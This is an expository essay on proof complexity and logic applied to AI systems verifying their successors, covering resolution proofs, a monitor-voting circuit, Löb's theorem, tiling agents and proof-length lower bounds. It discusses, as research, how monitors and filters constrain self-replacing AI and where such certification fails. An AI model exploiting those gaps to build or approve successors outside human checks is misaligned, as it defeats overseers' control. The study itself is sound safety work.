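# What proof complexity and solver scaling imply for AI systems verifying their successors

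## What it means for an AI system to verify its successor

A successor is an AI system that will take over the role of the system that built or approved it. A verified handoff happens only after a person or program has proved a stated property of the successor and a checker has accepted the proof. A proof here is a written chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A long record of passed tests does not qualify, because tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Whether such proofs can exist, and how much work they take, is partly a question for logic and for proof complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how long proofs have to be. It is also partly an empirical question about what current tools can prove.

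The question has become less remote. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a trend toward a system that designs its own successor, with the caveat "We are not there yet". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said it was more likely than not that by the end of 2028 someone could tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and it would do so with no further help.

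The theoretical form of the question is older. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how an agent can reason reliably about a successor more intelligent than itself. The parent can't do this by simulating the successor, because if it could work out what the successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be the smarter of the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the relationship between parent and successor as an odd principal/agent problem, in which the principal decides exactly what the agent looks like but the agent is much more capable.

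Proof is attractive here because it can cover every input without listing what the successor does on each one, but it has never been the only candidate. In an abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares wrote that real agents probably would not base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, and that proof was the best model of abstract reasoning then available. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch results for agents that maximize expected utility instead.

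*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) provides a small example of a verified handoff. In its stack of interpreters (programs that run other programs), a running program may replace the rule for applying functions if it submits a proof that the new rule preserves existing behavior. The proof assistant Lean checks every step of the proof with a small core program, then accepts or rejects it. One accepted change lets a number act as a function that multiplies, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. A change that would double every numeric result is rejected because no proof exists that it preserves existing behavior. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. This handoff replaces only one rule of an interpreter, which is far less than replacing an AI system.

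### Five costs

Someone who calls a proof about a successor "too expensive" may mean any of five things.

One difficulty is writing the specification, the precise statement of the property to be proved. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone that must obey certain rules of engagement, which they think current verification techniques could handle, with an artificial general that must run a whole war. It is hard even to say what one would prove about the general. Their example of a goal that sounds concrete is the amount of diamond in the world. Diamond can be defined in terms of atoms, but an agent's model of the world may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to an atom, so somebody has to supply the link. Beame's *CSE 599S Course Notes* gives "This code is bug-free" as a statement one might want to prove, but it can't be proved until someone specifies what counts as a bug.

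The length of the shortest proof that a system meets its specification depends on the statement and the rules of proof, not on the prover's skill. If that proof would not fit on all the world's disks, a better prover will not help, and the only options are to change the rules, the statement or the design.

Finding a proof takes at least as long as writing it down, and possibly far longer. A proof is one kind of certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm a claim without redoing the search that produced the data. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects the certificate.

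Finally, verification requires trusting the checker. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to prove its claim about the real design: the checker's code, the hardware it runs on, the rules of logic, and the translation of the design into symbols. Amin traces the usual way of keeping this base small to LCF, a proof program that Robin Milner built in the 1970s, where a complex untrusted front end produces evidence and a small trusted core validates it.

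### Three ways to be larger

"A more capable successor" is also ambiguous, and evidence about one sense of it may say little about the others.

A successor may have more parameters or more code than its predecessor. Measurements of solvers, neural network verifiers and verified software are relevant to this kind of growth, as are attempts to base proofs on an understanding of a network's internals. Lower bounds on proof length and results on the difficulty of finding proofs are also relevant, because they relate effort to the size of the formula that describes the design.

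A successor may instead run for more computing steps. Atserias, in *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving*, gives an encoding that shows the difference. The machine stays fixed at three states, but the formula encoding whether it accepts some word of n symbols grows with n, because each symbol adds new variables and clauses. Work on weak checkers and untrusted provers applies most directly to this case, because the checker lacks the resources to repeat the computation. Lower bounds on proof length also apply once someone has unrolled a run into a formula in this way.

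Finally, a successor may reason more strongly without being any bigger. It may accept axioms that its parent does not, and so prove theorems that its parent cannot. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that building the next one serves a fixed goal. To do so, each agent must prove that the next agent's logic is consistent, because an inconsistent logic can prove anything, including that a harmful action serves the goal. Löb's theorem makes this hard to prove because it limits what a formal theory can prove about its own soundness. The theorem is relevant only to this sense of "larger". Systems that have verified themselves mostly provide evidence about size, though they provide some evidence about strength of reasoning when the verified program is itself a proof checker.

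### Why "never" is harder to prove than "sometimes"

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how their difficulty grows with the length of the input. P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Beame gives the example of whether 1,906,001 is composite. The equation 1,906,001 = 1,009 × 1,889 proves that it is, however long the factors took to find. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a certificate.

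Suppose a design takes a fixed number of input bits and computes its output quickly. Whether it misbehaves on some input is then an NP question, because a single bad input proves that it does. The claim that it never misbehaves poses a coNP question, since one run on a bad input refutes the claim, but nothing comparably short obviously confirms it for every input.

Both questions are usually written as SAT problems. SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a CNF formula true. A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations. SMT extends SAT to arithmetic, arrays and other theories. If the formula describes the design together with a misbehavior, a satisfying assignment is a counterexample, and a proof that none exists is a proof of safety.

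Atserias calls the difference in size between the two an annoying asymmetry, and a result from 2016 by Heule, Kullmann and Marek, which he cites, shows how wide it can get. One can split the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². With 7,825 numbers one cannot. The certificate for the possible case is one bit per number, less than a kilobyte. The proof for the impossible case took 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times as much. (That is the length of the proof they found. A shorter one may exist.)

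To ask precisely whether this gap comes from particular methods or from proof itself, we need a definition of proof that favors no method. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) gives one. It defines a proof system as a set of rules under which a program can check any proposed proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. Formally, a proof system is a polynomial-time function f that maps strings onto the set of true statements, and a string x is a proof of y when f(x) = y. *The Complexity of Propositional Proofs* (Segerlind, 2007) lists the requirements: every true statement has a proof, no false statement has one, and proofs are easy to check.

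The definition doesn't limit the length of a proof. A truth table therefore counts, although it has 2ⁿ rows for a formula with n variables. The full log of a correct solver that reports "unsatisfiable" also counts, as does a derivation in the set theory that underlies most mathematics. Cook and Reckhow showed that some proof system gives every tautology (a formula true under all assignments) a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP = coNP. They conjectured that no conventional system does.

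Even if the conjecture is true, the safety of a given successor may still have a short proof. The conjecture concerns the worst statements of each length, and a designer need not choose a successor whose safety claim is one of them. Amin's scheme requires the proposer to submit each change with its proof, so it never accepts designs without a feasible proof. The theorem does not establish how much capability designers give up by restricting themselves to provable designs.

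### Resolution, Frege and extended Frege

Proof systems differ in what a single line may contain. In resolution, every line is a clause, and the only rule derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The rule is sound because A must hold if x is false, and B must hold if x is true. To prove a formula unsatisfiable, one applies the rule until it yields the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Beame shows that the refutations produced by today's main family of SAT solvers are resolution refutations, so any limit on resolution also applies to those solvers, whatever their search strategy.

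A Frege system is a textbook proof system for propositional logic. Each line of a proof can be any propositional formula, and a typical rule derives B from A and "A implies B". The choice of Frege system hardly matters, because Cook and Reckhow proved that proofs in one can be translated into any other with at most polynomial growth in size.

Extended Frege also lets you give a long formula a short name and use the name from then on, which can make a proof much shorter. In one argument for the pigeonhole principle that Cook and Reckhow work through, each round of substitution triples the length of the formulas, so twenty rounds multiply it by about 3.5 billion. Naming each intermediate formula keeps every line short.

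### A small circuit, line by line

Suppose a voting circuit decides whether a system may act. Three monitors each produce one bit, a, b and c, where true means approval. The circuit has three AND gates, p = (a and b), q = (a and c) and r = (b and c), and an output gate m = (p or q or r), so the system acts when at least two monitors approve. The property to prove is that monitor c cannot trigger an action alone: if a and b are both false, m is false.

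Beame's translation gives each gate its own variable and adds clauses that force it to match the gate's output. For p these are "not p or a", "not p or b" and "not a or not b or p". The gates q and r each get three clauses of the same form. The output gate gets "not m or p or q or r", "not p or m", "not q or m" and "not r or m". The circuit has thirteen clauses in total, and the negated property adds "m", "not a" and "not b". Any assignment that satisfied all sixteen would be a case where c alone made m true. The refutation needs only seven of these clauses.

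| Line | Clause | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | not m or p or q or r | output gate |
| 2 | not p or a | gate p |
| 3 | not q or a | gate q |
| 4 | not r or b | gate r |
| 5 | m | negated property |
| 6 | not a | negated property |
| 7 | not b | negated property |
| 8 | p or q or r | 1 and 5, on m |
| 9 | a or q or r | 8 and 2, on p |
| 10 | a or r | 9 and 3, on q |
| 11 | a or b | 10 and 4, on r |
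| 12 | b | 11 and 6, on a |
| 13 | empty clause | 12 and 7, on b |

The variable c appears nowhere in the table, so the proof covers both of its values without treating them separately. This is how a proof can be shorter than a list of cases. With three inputs the proof saves no work, because the truth table has only eight rows. For a circuit with 100 monitors that also acts when any two approve, the same argument takes 5,050 resolution steps, while the truth table has about 10³⁰ rows.

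If someone wired gate r as "b or c", the input a = false, b = false, c = true would make m true. Running the circuit once on those three bits would be enough to prove the design wrong.

The example also shows that a valid proof establishes only what its specification states. This proof does not rule out a faulty monitor, or b and c approving something they should not, because the specification covers neither. And if the sixteen clauses do not match the circuit that was built, the refutation is still correct, but it does not show that the built circuit meets the specification.

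### Checking and searching

A program checks the table in one pass. For each derived line, it looks up the two earlier lines, confirms that one contains the variable and the other its negation, and compares the result of combining them with the derived line. Checking twice as many lines of similar width takes about twice as long.

Finding a certificate can be much harder than checking one. The sixteen clauses allow twenty different first steps, not counting those that produce a clause that is always true. Six steps with twenty options each would make 64 million sequences, though many of these are the same steps in a different order. In general, there are 2ˢ possible certificates of s bits, so doubling s doubles the time needed to read a certificate but squares the number of candidates.

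No serious solver goes through the candidates blindly. On this circuit, a SAT solver needs no guesses. With a and b false, lines 2, 3 and 4 force p, q and r to be false, and line 1 then contradicts m. A solver guesses only when it runs out of forced values, and a modern solver records the reason for each failed guess as a new clause so that it doesn't repeat the failure. The number of possible proofs therefore indicates only how long a naive search would take. Proof length sets a firm lower limit on solving time because, as Beame points out, just writing down a long proof takes a long time.

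The best possible method for finding a proof takes at least as long as writing out the shortest one and at most as long as blind search. That range is wide, and nobody knows in general where the best method falls within it. Cook and Reckhow noted that if P equaled NP, which is still an open question in 2026, a single algorithm could decide in time polynomial in n whether any given statement of set theory has a proof of length n or less.

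## Logical limits on proving a successor's reasoning sound

Suppose a successor decides what to do by proving statements. Its parent can read the code and confirm that the successor acts only on valid proofs, but this helps only if the parent can also show that what the successor proves is true. Two theorems of mathematical logic limit the parent's ability to show this. They apply to formal theories, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules of inference. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and sound if everything it proves is true.

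### The theorems of Gödel and Löb

In his second incompleteness theorem (1931), Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms.

By itself, a theory's inability to prove its own consistency is less of a loss than it sounds. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so such a proof should not reassure anyone who doubts the theory. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) emphasizes a consequence of the theorem, that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories. Whatever axioms a parent uses, there are sound successors whose consistency it can't prove.

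Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory T proves "□P implies P" for a single statement P, where □P means "T proves P", then T also proves P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) treats "□P implies P" as a proof system's trust in itself about P. Under that interpretation, Löb's theorem means a system can trust itself about P only when it can already prove P. Gödel's theorem is the case where P is 0 = 1, because "□(0 = 1) implies 0 = 1" is one way to write that T is consistent.

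The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves P, then T proves □P.
- Axiom K: T proves that □(P → Q) and □P together give □Q.
- Axiom 4: T proves □P → □□P.

The proof also needs a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Such sentences exist because arithmetic can encode sentences as numbers, which lets a sentence refer to its own provability. The proof then assumes that T proves □P → P.

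| Line | T proves | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → P) | choice of L |
| 2 | □L → □(□L → P) | 1, necessitation, K |
| 3 | □L → (□□L → □P) | 2, K |
| 4 | □L → □□L | axiom 4 |
| 5 | □L → □P | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → P | 5 and the assumption |
| 7 | L | 6 and 1 |
| 8 | □L | 7, necessitation |
| 9 | P | 6 and 8 |

### The obstacle for an agent that acts on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most direct way to set this up fails.

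Let the parent take an action b only if T proves Safe(b). Switching on a successor is itself an action, so the parent needs a proof that it is safe. The successor follows the same rule with the same theory T. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves Safe(b).
2. If T proves Safe(b), then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

The parent can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), and by Löb's theorem T proves it only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved step 2 for every b, it would prove every action safe, including those it also proves unsafe, and would therefore be inconsistent. Grigoryan (2026), in *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, points out that this defeats the purpose of delegating, since the parent itself would have to prove that the action is safe.

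The parent doesn't need step 2 for its own actions, because it acts once it has a proof of Safe(b). The difficulty arises with a successor, because the parent must accept the conclusions of proofs that nobody has found yet.

An AI can't avoid the general principle by checking its successor's actions one at a time, because it can't predict every action of a smarter successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* uses that term for reasoning about a cognitive system whose exact outputs one can't predict. For example, the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but they understood how it searched the game tree, which gave them good reason to believe that it was searching for winning moves. In the formal setting, the successor's actions may appear only in general statements such as "for every action b that the successor takes", and such statements make step 2 necessary.

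### Weaker axioms for each generation

One way around this limit is to give the parent more axioms than the successor. Suppose T₁ is a theory T₀ plus the axiom that T₀ is consistent, T₂ is T₁ plus the axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, at least for claims of the form "this never happens". If T₀ proved such a claim and the event did happen, T₀ could also prove that it happened, because the run leading to it is finite. T₀ would then be inconsistent, which the parent's extra axiom rules out.

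This method allows only a limited number of handoffs because the theories run out. An agent that starts with T₅ can arrange five, and the last agent in the line cannot approve a successor this way. Each successor also reasons from weaker axioms than its parent, whereas one would want a more capable replacement to reason from stronger ones.

Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism replaces the list of theories with a single theory that contains an unspecified whole number, κ. Under an extra axiom scheme, if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, that statement is true of κ − 1. An agent acts when it can prove that no harm will follow within κ steps. If κ is zero, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the successor's proof, one step later, guarantees κ − 1 harmless steps, and the present step brings the total to κ. Each generation can therefore approve a successor that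 uses the same rule.

But the theory can't prove that κ is above zero. If it could, it would prove its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, be inconsistent. The agent therefore doesn't know how long its guarantee lasts, and it may not last at all. A person who believes the axioms for every value of κ can conclude that harm never comes, but the agent can't. The method also works only for goals that can be broken into steps.

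### A successor that loses no sooner

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes a toy problem that makes the remaining options easier to compare. Someone asks a program X whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every program in every chain of successors that starts from it. X can find out whether PA proves any given statement.

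A program that accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner is itself a winner, but it rejects its own copy, for the reason just derived. A program X that instead accepts Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner" accepts its own copy, but it also accepts every loser. Let P be "X accepts Y". A winner accepts only winners, so a PA proof of P would give a PA proof of "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner", and X would then accept Y. PA therefore proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P, whatever Y is.

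The repair that works is to count the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in one step. If PA is sound, no program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and the same argument applies to every larger number of steps. X accepts its own copy and every program that PA proves to be a winner.

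This rule can't approve a stronger reasoner of the same design. Let Y follow X's rule but look for proofs in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. X avoids losing in two steps exactly if PA is consistent, and Y avoids it exactly if the larger theory is consistent. If PA proved that Y loses no sooner than X, the larger theory would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) changes the definition of a good program instead. A program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good. If a program takes the chocolate and accepts exactly the successors that T proves good, then proving it good is trivial, because it accepts a successor only when the required proof exists. The parent no longer shows that later generations will be safe, only that a safety proof will exist at each handoff.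 Concluding that later generations will actually take the chocolate still requires believing what T proves. Payor calls the method brittle and gives the example that it rejects a harmless-looking successor that acts on a proof that a safety proof exists.

### Trust in probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that it does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is the best-known attempt to avoid the theorem's limits by using probabilities. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it without risking unlimited losses. In a comment on *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor says that a logical inductor comes to expect, over time, that its future probabilities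 will agree with its present ones, which is a form of self-trust. If it learns that its future self will assign probability p to an event, it assigns about p to that event now.

This guarantee holds in the limit, so any finite number of the inductor's judgments may be badly wrong, including those available on the day of a handoff. Demski and colleagues similarly complain that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything".

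Their own results concern agents that maximize expected utility under updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. They ask whether such an agent would ever strictly prefer to modify itself. Suppose a modification forces a particular response to some future observation. The agent could instead take an outwardly identical action now and choose its response when the observation arrives. If it expects its later choice to be at least as good as the forced one, it gains nothing by modifying itself.

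The theorem depends mostly on that "if." It assumes, among other things, that the agent values "whatever I will then judge best" at least as highly as the best specific response it could name today. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and concede that it comes close to violating the principle behind Vingean reflection. They also allow each modification to change only one response. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent's estimate be wrong by some amount ε and finds that the conclusion is then wrong by at most ε. This error still has to shrink toward zero as the agent learns, or it will be a permanent obstacle.

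Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem only concerns whether an agent has a motive to modify itself. An agent with bad goals or beliefs would have just as little reason to change itself, so the theorem doesn't help a checker determine whether a successor has a particular safety property.

### Proofs of bounded length

A real successor can only write proofs of limited length, so a parent might settle for a guarantee that the successor's theory has no contradiction short enough for the successor to reach. Write Con_T(n) for the statement that T has no proof of a contradiction with n symbols. If T is consistent, Con_T(n) is true and T can prove it, in the worst case by listing every string of that length. The quantity of interest is therefore the length of T's shortest proof of Con_T(n).

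Harvey Friedman raised the question in 1979 and proved that any T-proof of Con_T(n) has length at least n^ε, for some ε above zero that depends on T. The argument is a finite version of Gödel's and uses a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no T-proof of n symbols or fewer". The sentence is true, so any T-proof of it is longer than n symbols. T can derive it from Con_T(n) in a few steps, so Con_T(n) can't have a very short T-proof either.

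Friedman also asked whether polynomial length is enough, and Pudlák showed in the 1980s that it is, for PA, for the standard axioms of set theory and for a wide class of theories with finitely many axioms. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity. T can define truth for these formulas, though not for all its formulas at once, and can then show that every step of such a proof preserves truth. For these finitely axiomatized theories, and with a rule that allows an object to be named once it has been proved to exist, Pudlák reports that the length of the shortest proof grows at most in proportion to n and at least as fast as n/(log n)².

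A theory can prove that none of its proofs up to a given length reaches a contradiction, but it cannot prove this for all lengths with one argument. Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem (2016) makes this limit precise. Suppose T proves, in a single general argument, that for every large k, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. If f grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, then T proves P(k) for every large k. Capping the length of the successor's proofs therefore does not remove the Löbian obstacle if the parent must use one argument for every cap. Pudlák's proofs avoid the obstacle because each n has a separate proof, which gets longer as n grows.

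### Certifying a peer and certifying a stronger reasoner

These bounds are encouraging for a successor with the same axioms as its parent. If the successor's longest proof will have a billion symbols, then in the favorable case the parent's certificate of consistency up to that length has to be some fixed multiple of a billion symbols long.

The answer is probably much worse for a successor with stronger axioms. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák conjectured in the 1980s that for every theory S there is a consistent theory T such that no polynomial bounds the length of S-proofs of Con_T(n). Timothy Chow's *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) explains what such bounds would mean for someone who accepts only a weak system and wants reassurance about PA. Any proof they could read would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. For instance, if proof length grew as n^(log₂ n), excluding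 contradictions of up to a thousand symbols would take a proof of about 10³⁰ symbols.

In 1989 Krajíček and Pudlák proved that the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that propositional logic has no optimal proof system, meaning one whose proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. The two are linked by the same reasoning that justifies T₀'s proofs within T₁. Suppose S has short proofs of Con_T(n), and T has a short proof that some formula F is a tautology. S can prove that if an assignment made F false, T could prove this by evaluating F, and would then have a short contradiction. Con_T(n) rules that out, so F is a tautology. If this works for every consistent T, S's proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system, so S is optimal.

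In the other direction, each Con_T(n) translates into a propositional formula of size polynomial in n. Some proof system has short proofs of all these formulas, because a system can take them as axioms. An optimal system must then have short proofs of them too, and a theory that includes the statement that the optimal system is sound has short proofs of Con_T(n).

The conjecture is still open (Monroe, *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, 2026). *Recursive Jump Operators and Optimal Proof Systems* (2026) counts the existence of an optimal proof system for tautologies among the main open questions of proof complexity. Proving the conjecture would also show that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

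Pudlák's more specific conjecture is that if T proves the consistency of S, then S has no polynomial-length proofs of T's bounded consistency. Adding axioms that S can't prove is not always enough to rule out such proofs. Pavel Hrubeš constructed a true sentence that S can't prove, such that S still has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for S plus that sentence. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), by Freund and Pakhomov, gives a less artificial example. PA has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for PA plus a weakened consistency axiom that PA can't prove. A parent can therefore use polynomial-length proofs to certify some successors that are strictly stronger than itself.

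The k-state Busy Beaver number is the longest time that a halting machine with k states can run. Monroe shows that if no optimal proof system exists, every sound parent theory lacks polynomial-length certificates for a certain weak theory of arithmetic plus one true axiom that gives this number, once k is large enough. The successor's extra strength could then consist of a single fact about which programs halt.

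Bounded trust passes down a line of successors. Pudlák shows that if R has polynomial-length proofs of bounded consistency for S, and S has them for T, then R has them for T. But the exponents multiply, so if each generation squares the length, ten generations raise it to the power 1,024, which is still polynomial but too long to be practical.

If the conjecture is false, a parent could adopt one theory and have polynomial-length certificates for every consistent successor theory, but the parent might still have no practical way to find them.

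### Why a successor would want stronger axioms

A successor could avoid these drawbacks by keeping its parent's axioms, but some of its proofs would be longer than they would be in a stronger theory. Gödel noticed in 1936 that a stronger theory proves new theorems and also shortens the proofs of some old ones. For suitable pairs of theories, no computable function bounds the reduction in length.

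Bounded consistency statements are an example. Con_S(n) is the statement that S has no proof of a contradiction with n or fewer symbols. If T proves that S is consistent, it can prove Con_S(n) by substituting n into that theorem, which adds only about log n symbols to a proof of fixed length. Pudlák's lower bound on the length of S's own proof of Con_S(n) is n/(log n)², up to a constant factor. For n equal to a trillion, that is about 600 million symbols, while T needs only a few dozen beyond its fixed-length proof.

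This advantage comes from the axiom "S is consistent". If Pudlák's more specific conjecture is true, the same axiom also makes the proofs needed to certify the successor in S too long to be practical.

### Certifying actions instead of logic

One may object that none of this matters, because a parent should care about what its successor does. The three-monitor voting circuit has no axioms, and the proof that monitor c can't trigger an action alone didn't refer to any.

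For many properties the objection is right. Suppose the successor controls a drug pump and the specification is that no dose exceeds a limit. The parent can place a filter on the output and prove that every dose that passes is within the limit. The successor can then use any axioms, even inconsistent ones. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because the filter tests only the dose, not the reasoning behind it.

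The problem is harder when no program can directly test whether an act is safe. The safety of a change to a power grid, for example, may depend on years of consequences, so the filter has to accept evidence instead. If it accepts proofs of safety in T, the parent's claim that everything that passes is safe is again □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

One way to proceed is to keep the filter running after the handoff and check each proof as it arrives. Anyone with a T-proof of Safe(b) has proved Safe(b) in T and needs no general principle about proofs not yet written. Amin's scheme handles changes to an interpreter this way, with a new proof for each change. Under this approach, the successor must justify every act from axioms the filter accepts, so it cannot use the shorter proofs that stronger axioms would allow. The people who chose T also need grounds for believing it other than a proof in T.

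Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a stricter division of labor, in which the second agent may think but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its source code off limits.

When a direct test exists and the design has a fixed size and running time, "no input leads to a forbidden act" is a finite statement. If it is true, even a truth table can prove it, and the remaining obstacle is the length of the proof.

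## Lower bounds on the length of proofs

A lower bound on proof length is a theorem that every proof of a statement in a particular proof system has at least a certain number of lines. Researchers usually prove such bounds for a family of formulas, one for each whole number n, and work out how fast the shortest proofs must grow as n increases. Growth of 2^Ω(n) is at least as fast as 2^(cn), where c is a positive constant that the theorem may leave unspecified. Superpolynomial growth is faster than every fixed power of n.

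### The pigeonhole formulas

The best-known family comes from the pigeonhole principle, by which n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Let the variable x_ij mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. For each pigeon i, the clause "x_i1 or x_i2 or … or x_in" requires it to sit in some hole. For each hole j and each pair of pigeons i and k, the clause "not x_ij or not x_kj" forbids them from sharing it. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, the formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, and no assignment satisfies them all. The same clauses express the claim that eleven jobs can each have exclusive use of one of ten machines.

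Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the length of the shortest resolution refutations of the pigeonhole formulas is not bounded by any polynomial. The lecture notes *More Pigeons, and a Proof Complexity Lower Bound* give the theorem in its usual form, a lower bound of 2^Ω(n). Brute force comes close to this bound. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* mentions trivial resolution proofs whose number of lines is 2ⁿ times a polynomial.

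A person sees the contradiction by comparing two numbers, but expressing a count in clauses can require a huge number of them. Saying that at least five of ten holes are full takes 210 clauses, one for each set of six holes. Saying that at least 50 of 100 holes are full takes about 10²⁹ clauses.

### Why short refutations can be made narrow

In 1999 Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson found a general method that can prove almost all the resolution lower bounds known at the time. A literal is a variable or its negation, and the width of a clause is its number of literals. The width of a refutation is the width of its widest clause. If a formula has N variables and clauses of width at most w₀, and every refutation of it has width at least w, then every refutation has at least exp(Ω((w − w₀)²/N)) lines. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (Liew, 2026) uses this form of the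 bound.

Gryaznov and Talebanfard (2024), in *Bounded-Depth Frege Lower Bounds for Random 3-CNFs via Deterministic Restrictions*, outline the proof. Take a refutation with S lines, assume w₀ is small, and call a clause wide if it has more than w/2 literals. The idea is to fix variables until no wide clause is left. Fixing a variable throughout a refutation leaves a refutation of a simpler formula, and each variable is either forced or live:

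- A forced variable has a value that leaves the required width unchanged. Give it that value, at no cost.
- A live variable lowers the required width by exactly one, whichever value it takes.

Once the forced variables are gone, each wide clause contains more than w/2 of at most 2N live literals. Some literal therefore occurs in at least a fraction w/4N of the wide clauses. Making it true satisfies those clauses, which removes them from the proof, and the required width falls by one. After about (4N/w) ln S such rounds, no wide clause is left. The remaining refutation has width at most w/2, so the rounds must have lowered the required width by at least w/2. Therefore (4N/w) ln S ≥ w/2, or ln S ≥ w²/8N.

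Every refutation of a formula with 10,000 variables and a required width of 2,000 thus has at least e⁵⁰ lines, or about 5 × 10²¹. If the required width is only 200, the bound is e^0.5, or about 1.6 lines, which excludes nothing.

The required width has to be found separately, and *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013) does this with a standard method. For each clause in a refutation, the method counts the fewest original clauses that together imply it. This count is one for an original clause, and it is large for the empty clause if every small set of original clauses is satisfiable. A resolution step produces a clause whose count is at most the sum of the counts of the two clauses it combines, so some clause C in the refutation has a medium-sized count.

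Suppose that one original clause in this set has a private variable, which occurs in no other clause of the set. Then C must contain that variable too. If it didn't, one could take an assignment that makes C false and satisfies the other clauses in the set, and flip the private variable to satisfy the clause that contains it. The whole set would then be true and C false, which contradicts the choice of C. So if every medium-sized set has many private variables, C is wide.

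The relation gives no useful bound for the full pigeonhole formula, because the formula has about n² variables and refutations of width about 2n. Restricting each pigeon to a few holes, fixed in advance, solves this. The restriction sets most of the variables to false and turns any refutation of the full formula into a refutation of the restricted one with no more lines. If the permitted holes are well spread, the restricted formula needs width w proportional to n, and its number of variables N is also proportional to n. So w²/N is proportional to n, and Haken's exponential bound follows.

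### Random formulas and deeper lines

Random formulas help check whether the pigeonhole formulas are exceptions. Suppose a formula's clauses, each with three literals, are chosen at random over n variables. Each clause excludes an eighth of all assignments, so a formula with more than about 5.2n clauses is almost certainly unsatisfiable when n is large. Galesi credits Chvátal and Szemerédi with extending Haken's method to random formulas in 1986. Adding clauses can shorten the shortest refutation but never lengthen it, so a bound is stronger if it holds for formulas with more clauses. Beame and Pitassi (1996), in *Simplified and improved resolution lower bounds*, proved that refutations are still exponentially long with almost n^(6/5) clauses, which is about 16 million for a million variables.

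Random formulas of this density are therefore typically hard for resolution. Formulas from designed systems differ because they have structure that a proof can use. For example, the voting circuit with 100 monitors needed only 5,050 resolution steps.

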